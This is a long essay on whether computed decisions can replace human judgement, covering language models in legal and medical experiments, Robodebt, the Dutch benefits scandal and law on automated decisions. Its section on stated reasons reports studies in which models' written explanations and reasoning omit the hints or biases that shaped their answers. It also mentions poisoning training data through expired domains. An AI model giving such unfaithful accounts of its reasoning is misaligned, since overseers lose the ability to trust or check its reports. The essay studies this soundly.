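The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used these ideas to argue that computers were limited in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Programs of that time worked from facts and rules that programmers had typed in. A program had to find the facts that mattered in a given situation, and Dreyfus argued that rules for finding them would need further rules, as in Kant's regress. He and his brother Stuart later described how people become experts. A learner driver changes gear at the speed her instructor names, while an experienced driver does it without thinking about her speed. They held that the experienced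 driver had learned this from thousands of cases and would drive worse if she went back to following rules.

If people acquire expertise from cases, perhaps machines can too. To train a language model, developers give it a stretch of text and have it assign a probability to every possible next word. A program then adjusts the model's billions of weights to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. After repeating this over an enormous amount of text, the developers adjust the weights again to favour answers that people rate highly. They don't have to write rules for individual cases, such as a rule that a ring doesn't count as a weapon.

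The model still calculates, since someone with a copy of the weights and many lifetimes to work could find its answer by hand without exercising any judgement about the case. The rules they followed would be arithmetic, though, and would not mention rings, stolen books or patients. Aristotle and Dancy argued that nobody could list everything that matters in a decision, but that does not rule out arithmetic that responds to all of it. The third step of the argument is therefore false if it means that a computer can take account only of what someone listed.

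Walsh and colleagues could not turn the catch-all at the end of New York's list of exclusions into code. A doctor could now give its wording and a patient's chart to a language model and get an answer with reasons, but the quality of that answer would need to be tested.

Dreyfus discussed learning machines in a 1992 edition of his book. He accepted that they avoided his objection about rules, but doubted that they would generalise as people do. Suppose a learner sees that the first three numbers in a series are 2, 4 and 6. The rule 2n fits them, but so does 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3). The fourth number is 8 under the first rule and 14 under the second, and nobody can tell from the examples which rule the learner has picked up. Ludwig Wittgenstein had imagined a pupil who adds 2 correctly as far as 1,000 and then continues 1,004, 1,008, sure that he is going on in the same way. John McDowell,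 in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), used this case to argue that even in arithmetic people agree because they share ways of responding, so a kind person can know what kindness requires without having a formula for it. Dreyfus thought that people also generalise in roughly similar ways because they share bodies and needs, which a network does not have.

Learning from examples can go wrong, as a hospital project in the 1990s showed. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat those at lowest risk at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked. A hospital that relied on the prediction to send such patients home would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

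The researchers caught the mistake because that model's rules were readable. Rich Caruana had trained a neural network on the same records, and it was the most accurate of the models. He and his colleagues wrote in 2015 that they had decided it was too risky to use, because it might have learned other patterns like the one about asthma that nobody could see.

### What Smith and Stader think is missing

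The Canadian philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith accepted that machines learn from examples but denied that they judge. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, he used "reckoning" for the calculative rationality at which computers excel, and counted both trained systems and older rule-based ones as reckoners. The University of Toronto, where he worked, summarises his idea of judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. More computing power would not supply this. According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, he located the barrier in how algorithms engage with the world.

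Smith meant, roughly, that someone with judgement distinguishes the world from her picture of it and cares about getting the world right. Suppose a chart records normal blood pressure but the patient is grey and doesn't respond. A doctor will stop trusting the chart, because she was using it only to find out about him. A program that scores the chart has only the chart to use. Smith thought ordinary words hide this difference, and proposed putting special marks around terms such as "recognition" and "decision-making" when people apply them to computers. Moser (2021) adopts these marks to argue that algorithms may be changing our morality by suppressing judgement.

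Researchers could test part of Smith's claim by giving a system a chart with contradictory entries, letting it request new measurements, and seeing whether it requests them when a careful doctor would. If it always did, Smith could reply that it was still only reckoning, with more data. But the difference would then no longer affect any diagnosis, and a patient might wonder why it matters. Perhaps the best answer is that it matters after a mistake. A doctor who misreads a chart can regret it, owe the family an explanation and lose her licence. If commitment involves this, no test of a system's answers could detect it, because commitment is partly a relation between the person who decides and the people who bear the result.

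The philosopher Daniel Stader disagrees with Arendt and Weizenbaum in a different way. He thinks calculation never replaces judgement, because a calculation means nothing until people connect it to some purpose. Programmers decide what counts as an input, and people select the data and interpret the output. He also thinks that people draw on a tradition when they judge and face an open future, so they can revise their concepts as they apply them, while an algorithm's terms stay fixed. An output is therefore like a prejudice in the old sense, a judgement someone made earlier that others now rely on without making it again themselves. Stader accepts that people can't live without prejudices, but he wants developers to disclose the judgements that went into a system.

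Lindia (2024) argues in *Algorithms Don't Have A Past* that an algorithm hardens both the programmer's prejudices and those in the examples in its dataset, and suggests that full transparency may be impossible. A programmer could perhaps list her own assumptions, but nobody could list all the judgements other people have made in the text used to train a language model, because they cover almost every subject.

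No experiment could refute Stader's main claim, since people would have to interpret a machine's output however good it was, but they also have to interpret a thermometer's reading. And if a score settles a defendant's case, it helps him little that people gave the score its meaning. Stader's claim about fixed concepts is easier to examine, and language models make it less convincing. If a user explains that a court uses a word in an unusual sense, the model will often use it correctly for the rest of the conversation, although its weights have not changed.

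### A language model as a judge

Aristotle's equity requires a judge to notice when a rule gives the wrong result. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested how a language model responds in such cases. They used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, to repeat an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn in which 31 American federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The materials, which were the same for the model as for the judges, came in four versions: the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

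In one experiment, judges responded to sympathy for the defendant much more than to precedent, while GPT-4o did the opposite. Law students in the same experiment resembled GPT-4o. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) tried to make the model decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel would rule and told it to consider sympathy, but it kept writing opinions that dismissed the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant.

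The 31 judges were split across four versions, so only about eight saw each one, and the result for the judges is fragile. It is also unclear which pattern is better. A judge who is swayed by a sympathetic defendant may be practising equity, or may be giving a likeable war criminal an undeserved advantage. Posner and Saran suggest that the model's resemblance to students counts against it, since most people would not want students as judges. But students may follow precedent because professors grade them on it, and judges may depart from it because nobody grades them. Experience can make judges wiser, but it can also make them confident enough to indulge their own preferences. Posner and Saran say that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old questions about what law is.

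Their summary, which another language model drafted and they lightly edited, suggests that this formalism is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture, but later evidence makes that doubtful. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice. The same architecture can therefore produce either behaviour, but the models did not balance the two. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Asking the models to predict what a judge would do made them somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people.

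These models can take in almost any fact that someone can describe, but they often give it no weight in their decisions. Critics used to expect computers to be rigid for a different reason, that a program could not take in a fact nobody had encoded. *AI and the Law* describes a related experiment on contracts in which people sometimes gave up their rights and shared a loss when the other party faced real hardship. GPT-4o almost never did, and it treated strict enforcement as morally as well as legally right.

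A litigant sometimes has good reason to prefer an AI model because it applies rules rigidly. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner discussed an experiment on the rules for choosing which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and made some factual and legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

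Katz and Zamir also found far less noise in the models' decisions than in people's. But decisions vary more between models than within one model. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, asked five models whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity arises and he can fully compensate the other party. Vanderbilt Law School's account of the same 158,388 decisions, also titled *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, reports that GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. If half of a country's courts used GPT-5 and half used Claude Opus 4.1, two courts picked at random would disagree on this question about half the time. Telling the models to act as attorneys did not make their answers more alike, because it moved some towards breach and others away from it.

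None of these legal experiments measures how good a model's judgement is, because nobody has a set of correct answers for balancing law against mercy. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Language models and diagnosis

Diagnoses can usually be checked against a correct answer, and language models have done very well at making them. In a randomised trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as the usual references. Graders who did not know which doctors had used the model gave a median score of 76% to the group with GPT-4 and 74% to the group without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone, with a prompt the researchers had written, scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

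In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Tao Tu and other Google researchers tested a model called AMIE on conversations with actors, who played patients in 159 scenarios. The actors typed messages to either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which. The researchers reported that AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialist doctors rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26, including some about manner. The doctors were at a disadvantage because most do not normally consult with patients by typing.

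Written cases may also make a model look better than it is, because the writer has already picked out the facts that matter. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tried to avoid this with 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Their system began with a short summary and had to ask questions and order tests. Its most accurate configuration correctly diagnosed 85.5% of the cases, compared with 20% for a group of 21 doctors. But the researchers did not let the doctors consult colleagues, books or search engines, as doctors normally would with such hard cases.

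Peter Brodeur and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1 model on unedited records from a Boston emergency department. Using the records from each patient's arrival, when staff had written down the least, the model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it for about two-thirds of patients. Two experienced doctors working from the same records did so for about half.

These results seriously weaken the objection that computers work from too little information. SOFA uses six numbers, while these models process notes written in ordinary language and can request more information. They still depend on what people notice and write down, so a nurse who sees that a patient has turned grey may supply the most important fact. The trials mostly add to the evidence, which Meehl began collecting, that calculation often beats experts where someone can later check the answer. A doctor who has diagnosed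 cancer in a frail patient still has to decide with the patient whether to treat it, and they could not find the correct answer in any published case.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Moor thought a computer might one day justify a verdict well enough to satisfy people, and language models can now write a plausible justification for almost any verdict. But the justification may be unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

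In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few worked examples before each multiple-choice question. In one version, they reordered the options so that the correct answer in every example was A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and argued for it without mentioning the pattern. The researchers checked 426 explanations for biased answers and found only one that acknowledged the bias.

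Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

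Later that year, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that when a model had to work something out to benefit from a hint, the working nearly always appeared in the text. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to detect complicated schemes, but less so for a court, because a defendant's name or neighbourhood can influence a decision without any working out.

People also give inaccurate accounts of how they decide. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Posner said in his lecture that judges tell an "official story" that differs from how they really decide. He suspects that language models have learned only this story, because they train on published opinions.

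So a judge's opinion may be no more accurate about what caused her decision than a model's explanation is about its own. But the opinion commits her in later cases, where lawyers will cite it and she must either follow it or explain why she won't. Writing it may also change her mind, if she finds she can't write a convincing opinion for the result she wanted. By contrast, Katz and Zamir found that asking models for reasons hardly affected their decisions.

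Unfaithful reasons also make it harder to see where a decision came from. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* reports a speaker's warning that someone could plant a false idea in a model's training data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains. An American appellate judge has already consulted a model about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", though the answer did not decide the case and he disclosed that he had asked. Some lawyers hope that consulting models will make legal interpretation more objective. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, call this a false promise. The model's answer also contains choices, and a litigant cannot ask who made them.

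### Who stands behind the answer

Developers can make some of these choices public. Anthropic, for example, trains its models partly on a written list of principles, a method it calls constitutional AI. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, thinks this helps people see the general values behind a system but explains little about any particular decision. A principle does not determine how the model will apply it, a problem Kant would have recognised. Abiri also objects that a private company wrote the list, and proposes that citizens help draft one for their own jurisdiction. That would give the public a say in the principles, but a prisoner who thought the model had misapplied them would still need someone to take responsibility for the result.

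A parole board that relied on one of the incomprehensible programs Weizenbaum described would at least have known that it had no reasons to give a prisoner. If the board uses a language model, its chairman can read the prisoner a careful paragraph about his record and remorse, but neither of them can tell whether those things affected the model's recommendation. The paragraph might be right, but it becomes the chairman's own reasoning only if he checks it against the file and would be willing to defend it if the model had never produced it.

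Posner doesn't think human judges always have better grounds, and he accepts that some cases are so close that a judge might as well toss a coin. Even then, he told his audience, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

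## Computed decisions in public administration

Posner wants a person to make the decision so that the loser has someone to argue with, but people who depend on a government office have often wanted an official whose character and mood don't affect the result. The German sociologist Max Weber described this ideal in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, after his death. He wrote that a modern bureaucracy handles cases by calculable rules and "without regard for persons", so that an official gives a stranger the same pension as a cousin with the same claim.

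Weber thought that capitalism needed such offices, because a merchant cannot plan if his taxes depend on the collector's temper. He also saw that formal equality did little for people without property. They wanted courts and offices to make up for their circumstances, and officials can do that only by looking at each case.

The American historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt calculable rules when other people distrust their judgement. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". In 1853 British actuaries had enough standing to tell a parliamentary committee that no fixed rule could show whether a life insurance company was sound, and that this took an actuary's judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, by contrast, faced powerful opponents. From 1936 Congress required the benefits of the Corps's flood projects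 to exceed their costs. Railways, power companies and rival agencies disputed its calculations, and the Corps responded with increasingly detailed rules for making them.

Both explanations are probably right about some offices. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists efficiency, accuracy and consistency as the attractions of computed decisions, which are roughly Weber's reasons. The list leaves out a danger implied by Porter's account, that an official who calculates to avoid blame needs a number he can defend, which may not be accurate. But the public's distrust is sometimes justified, as it would be of the federal judges whose sentences for identical cases differed by years.

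Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by nobody", and in *On Violence* she described it as a tyranny without a tyrant. She wrote that a fully developed bureaucracy leaves nobody to argue with or to hear a grievance. Weber prized much the same impersonality, but a decision can be impersonal in his sense without being anonymous. A pension office can apply one rule to everyone and still give each applicant the name of an official who will explain the result and correct any errors. Australia's welfare agency moved away from that arrangement in 2015.

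### How Robodebt worked

In Australia, the amount of unemployment or student benefit a person is entitled to depends on what they earn each fortnight. Recipients used to declare these earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the benefits service of what was then the Department of Human Services. The tax office held figures from employers that might cover a whole year. For some years the department compared the two sets of figures and selected about 20,000 files a year where the differences were largest and an overpayment was most likely. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the recipient, and if necessary asked the employer for details of each payment.

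The scheme later known as Robodebt removed most of this work. Catherine Holmes, a former judge who led a royal commission into it, describes the scheme in an overview reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The department proposed to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. A computer found the discrepancies, and a letter told each recipient to go online and explain. If the recipient did not reply or could not show otherwise, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It did the same to people who confirmed that the annual figure was right, and nobody had warned them that it would. If the averaged income was more than a person could earn without losing benefit, the department claimed a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

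Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit. She correctly declares that she is earning nothing. Her employer reports $16,900 for the year, so the system calculates

16,900 ÷ 26 = $650 a fortnight,

and treats her as having earned $650 in every fortnight when she was on benefit. To see what this costs her, imagine a simplified benefit that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. Her supposed overpayment is then

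0.5 × (650 − 100) × 13 = $3,575.

The penalty brings the demand to $3,932.50, although she owes nothing.

Her average fortnightly income over the year was indeed $650, but the law based her benefit on her income in particular fortnights, and the mistake was to use the average as a proxy for that. The proxy would have been exact for somebody who earned $650 every fortnight. But people mostly claim benefits because their earnings have stopped or become irregular, so it was least reliable for the people the department used it on. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, gives the example of students in an Austaxpolicy article. The Australian tax year does not match the academic year, so a student's annual earnings are likely to combine months of study with months of work.

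The department also overestimated how much money there was to find. It assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant hundreds of thousands of debts, but a discrepancy often had an innocent explanation. Compliance officers had already reviewed the most promising 20,000 or so files from each year, and Holmes thought those had probably yielded most of the money.

#### Making the recipient do the checking

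Robodebt shifted the burden of proof from the department to recipients, who had to show that they did not owe a debt, sometimes for work done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since gone out of business, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare.

Holmes found that staff had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online. The letters went to the address the department had on file, and in pilots in 2015 only about 40% of recipients made contact. It was therefore predictable that most debts would be based on averaging. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

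The debt notices did not explain the calculation. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* observes that recipients therefore found it very hard to check whether a debt was wrong or to challenge it. The woman in the example would have needed only one sentence saying that the department had spread six months' wages over twelve months.

#### Four years of warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the proposal would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet the following month did not mention averaging. It claimed that the method of assessing income would not change and that no new legislation was needed. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save $1.7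 billion over five years.

In September 2016 the department expanded from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as it had once reviewed in a year. By January newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly false debts, some of whom had first heard about them from debt collectors. Ministers defended the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government departments, asked whether it was lawful. Officials gave him a new legal opinion in its favour and an untrue explanation of why the 2014 warning no longer applied. His report in April 2017 concluded that the debts the system raised were accurate given the information available, and ministers quoted it for years.

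Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department obeyed these rulings in the individual cases, did not appeal, and kept using the method on everyone else. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 outside lawyers told the government in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and officials never asked for a final version. The government did not consult the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, until two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The Solicitor-General agreed with the recipients, and in November 2019 the government stopped raising debts solely by averaging.

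On appeal, tribunal members exercised the judgement that the scheme lacked, and they got the law right. But an appeal corrects only one result, and a computer can apply the same faulty rule to thousands of other people before the next hearing, so the agency has to be willing to treat a successful appeal as evidence that the rule itself may be wrong.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. A class action brought victims a further $112 million in 2021. After the royal commission uncovered evidence of what officials had known, the government agreed to pay up to $475 million more under a settlement that the court approved in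 June 2026. The settlement includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt had contributed. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that payments based on assessments of individual losses should begin in mid-2028.

### Who ruled when nobody did

People created the scheme, and investigators with legal powers could find them, though "rule by nobody" would have been an accurate description to someone holding one of these letters. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) examined six people. It found that one official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the social services department while the 2015 Cabinet submission was being prepared, and another by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four.

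One of the four was Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. Holmes had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew that his department had advised a change in the law and did not ask why that advice had disappeared. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the anti-corruption body instead considered him entitled to rely on departmental advice. The body also did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because it lacked admissible evidence. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said that the investigation had cleared him of misleading Cabinet.

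Under Robodebt, a minister could rely on his department, the department could point to the Ombudsman, and the Ombudsman had relied on what the department told him. This could have happened without a computer. Weizenbaum had worried about programs so complicated that nobody could answer for them, but Robodebt's arithmetic was easy to check. People lost track of who was responsible because officials hid the method.

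The harm from Robodebt came from a calculation that left nobody free to ask what had happened, whether a clerk or a computer performed it. A compliance officer who telephoned the woman in the example would have learned within minutes that she had lost her job. Holmes found that minimising such contact was vital to the savings the department expected. Minimising contact also let the department make false claims faster than its old methods could have. In a manual version in 2015, staff did the processing but still relied on the employer's figure when a recipient didn't reply. Nataliya Ilyushina, quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, concludes that the machine did not fail and that people failed to judge its limits. She is right about the origin of the scheme, but her conclusion understates how much the calculation contributed to the harm.

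### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials demanded ruinous repayments of childcare benefits from tens of thousands of parents, mostly without making any errors in calculation. The tax office paid part of parents' childcare costs in advance and checked their claims later. From the mid-2000s, if a parent had failed to pay a small part of their own share, or could not prove they had paid it, the office often reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

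Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered 90% of it, and the mother could prove only €9,500 in total payments. A proportionate rule would allow her 90% of €9,500, or €8,550, and she would have to return €450 of the €9,000 she had received. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to return all €9,000. Parents lost homes and marriages over debts like these, which for some ran to tens of thousands of euros.

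From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a model trained on earlier cases to give applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the Dutch data protection authority later found its use unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials were not told why the model had selected an application. Separately, fraud teams stopped payments to all the families at certain childcare agencies because they suspected the agencies.

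The model therefore influenced who suffered, but the severity depended on the repayment rule, which people had made. The country's highest administrative court upheld that rule for years as the only possible reading of the statute, then reversed that position in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed the tax office, ministers, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the next month.

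Officials in the two countries made different mistakes. Australian law set a fair test, and the department replaced it with a bad proxy, so an accurate calculation would have prevented the false debts. Dutch officials mostly applied their rule as the courts understood it, and more accurate data would have led them to the same €9,000. The parents needed either a better rule or someone with the power to reject this one's absurd result. The better rule could have been just as mechanical, since taking 90% of what a parent had paid requires no judgement, so it is hard to blame the Dutch scandal on calculation in general. But the parents dealt with human officials, who believed that the law left them no choice, which suggests that a human decision is not protection enough.

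### Reasons, and someone to hear the answer

Both groups of victims had trouble finding out why they owed money. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a moral right to know. She bases this right on an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to adjust one's behaviour to the rules. The interest is especially important in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically leave, such as Centrelink, which has no alternative in Australia.

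Vredenburgh argues that protecting this interest requires both causal and normative explanations based on rules. A causal explanation would have shown the Robodebt victim that the system put her income at $650 because it had spread her wages over the year, and she could have answered with a letter of dismissal. A normative explanation would have given her the supposed justification for the rule, and she or a lawyer could then have replied that the law depended on actual fortnightly income. If she had known the rule in advance, she would also have kept her payslips.

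Explaining a decision to the person it affects is of little use unless someone will listen to their reply. The US Supreme Court made this point in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), when it held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The court required that recipients be allowed to speak to the decision-maker, because many could not write well enough to make their case on paper. Robodebt's designers gave little thought to whether people could use a website.

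Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations that such arguments call for, and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes. This doubt is more serious where an office uses a language model, since the reasons the model gives may have played no part in producing its answer. It doesn't excuse Robodebt, whose method could be explained in one sentence. Judging outcomes also avoids depending on confused and frightened people to complain. If the department had checked a random sample of 1,000 debts against payslips, it would have discovered the error within weeks.

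But an audit would have helped only if someone at the department had wanted to know the result. Officials who concealed legal advice for years would probably not have published an embarrassing audit, while 433,000 people who understood how the department had calculated their debts would have been difficult to ignore. Explanations help the people with the strongest motive to look for a mistake find it. An office that can't explain a decision could at least commission an outside audit, though that would do less for the person who has to pay in the meantime.

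### Huq's case against a general right to a human decision

None of this shows that the decision-maker must be human. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) criticizes lawmakers for adopting such a right without defining it precisely. He examines four possible grounds for it: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for the state to reason about each case individually, and harm to third parties. He finds that none of them justifies a general right.

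The evidence on bail counts against the claim that human decisions are more accurate, because most judges who overrode a risk score made worse decisions. Participation depends less on having a human decide than it may seem, since many officials decide on paper without meeting the person, and a computer could be programmed to ask for corrections before it reaches a result. As for individual treatment, an official with ten minutes for a file also sorts people into rough types, perhaps using fewer facts than a formula would. Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. A risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk go on to do the thing predicted. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* concludes more broadly that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and suggests that the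 public may one day prefer machines.

The Robodebt case mostly supports Huq's argument. Its victims needed a correct calculation, and Australia has since moved towards one by having employers report wages electronically each payday. A computer can use these figures to work out most fortnightly entitlements without averaging income or involving an official.

The Dutch case is harder for him because calibration is a standard for predictions, and deciding whether to take €9,000 from a mother over a missing €500 isn't a prediction. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that those who point to the flaws of human decision-makers overlook the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. One such consideration is mercy, which a legislature can't fully write down in advance. But the Dutch officials who applied the rule were human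 and showed little mercy. A right to a human decision would have helped the parents only if that human had the authority to depart from the rule.

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to challenge an automated decision, modelled on due process. This avoids the cost of having a person decide every routine case, but still provides human review when someone thinks the automated process has failed. The tribunal's experience with Robodebt suggests that people also need enough information to know they have something to contest, and that the agency should be required to change its rule when it keeps losing.

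### The law on automated decisions

The best-known legal right of this kind is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the result. The third exception matters most for public offices, because a government can automate benefit decisions by passing a law.

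Germany's rules for its own offices go further. Its Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the official would have had no discretion or room for evaluation. This nearly writes the distinction between calculation and judgement into law. This test alone might not have stopped a scheme like Robodebt, since officials have no discretion over what a person earned. However, the act also requires an office that automates decisions to consider relevant facts from the person concerned that the automatic procedure would miss.

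In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed an apparent loophole in the word "solely", under which a company could avoid the rule by producing a score and leaving the formal decision to someone else. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and the agency would not tell her how it had weighted her data. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, she would have no remedy, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how the score worked. The same reasoning could apply to a score that a public office buys from a contractor, or to one like COMPAS if European judges relied on it heavily enough.

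An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles applied to her data. Giving her an algorithm would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. The court's requirement is close to the causal explanation that Vredenburgh wants, but it wouldn't tell the woman whether the rule used to assess her was justified.

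The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, contains a separate right to an explanation. This right covers certain high-risk systems, including some that public authorities use to assess benefit claims, and it applies even when a person makes the final decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

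Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, keeps the old restrictions mainly for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations may automate most other significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them make representations and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Under the act, a decision counts as solely automated when no human was meaningfully involved, so a signature alone doesn't exempt it from the rules.

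The United States has no general federal equivalent, but states have addressed particular problems. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to decide whether treatment is medically necessary before a health insurer refuses it on that ground. Arizona and Texas passed similar laws in 2025. California has also issued rules, binding on businesses from January 2027, for automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. People can generally opt out unless the business offers an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. The rules do not cover the state's own agencies.

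In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that departments tell people in plain language when a computer makes decisions, publish the rules it follows and offer a clear route to review. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit such systems. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

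Lawyers disagree about how much the European model has achieved. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers the reasons for Article 22, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has "failed on all counts". He would rather the law strengthen people's own agency than insist on a human somewhere in the process. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points to a narrower fault, that Article 22 gives no guidance on judging the quality of a human review.

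AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for an AI system to read the transcript and evidence from an unemployment benefit hearing and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and either sign or revise it. If the referee revised it, the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Under the new British test, whether a claimant had received a human decision would depend on what the referee did in those five minutes.

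## Human approval of computed recommendations, from experiments to military targeting

In some armies, software now ranks, scores or recommends bombing targets and a person formally decides, much as in Nevada's plan for benefit claims. Defenders of these *decision support systems* say they preserve human judgement as long as a person must approve each result. Whether they are right depends on how often people reject recommendations and whether they reject the right ones.

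### What people do with a machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission), as when a nurse overlooks a patient's grey skin because the monitor is silent. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*.

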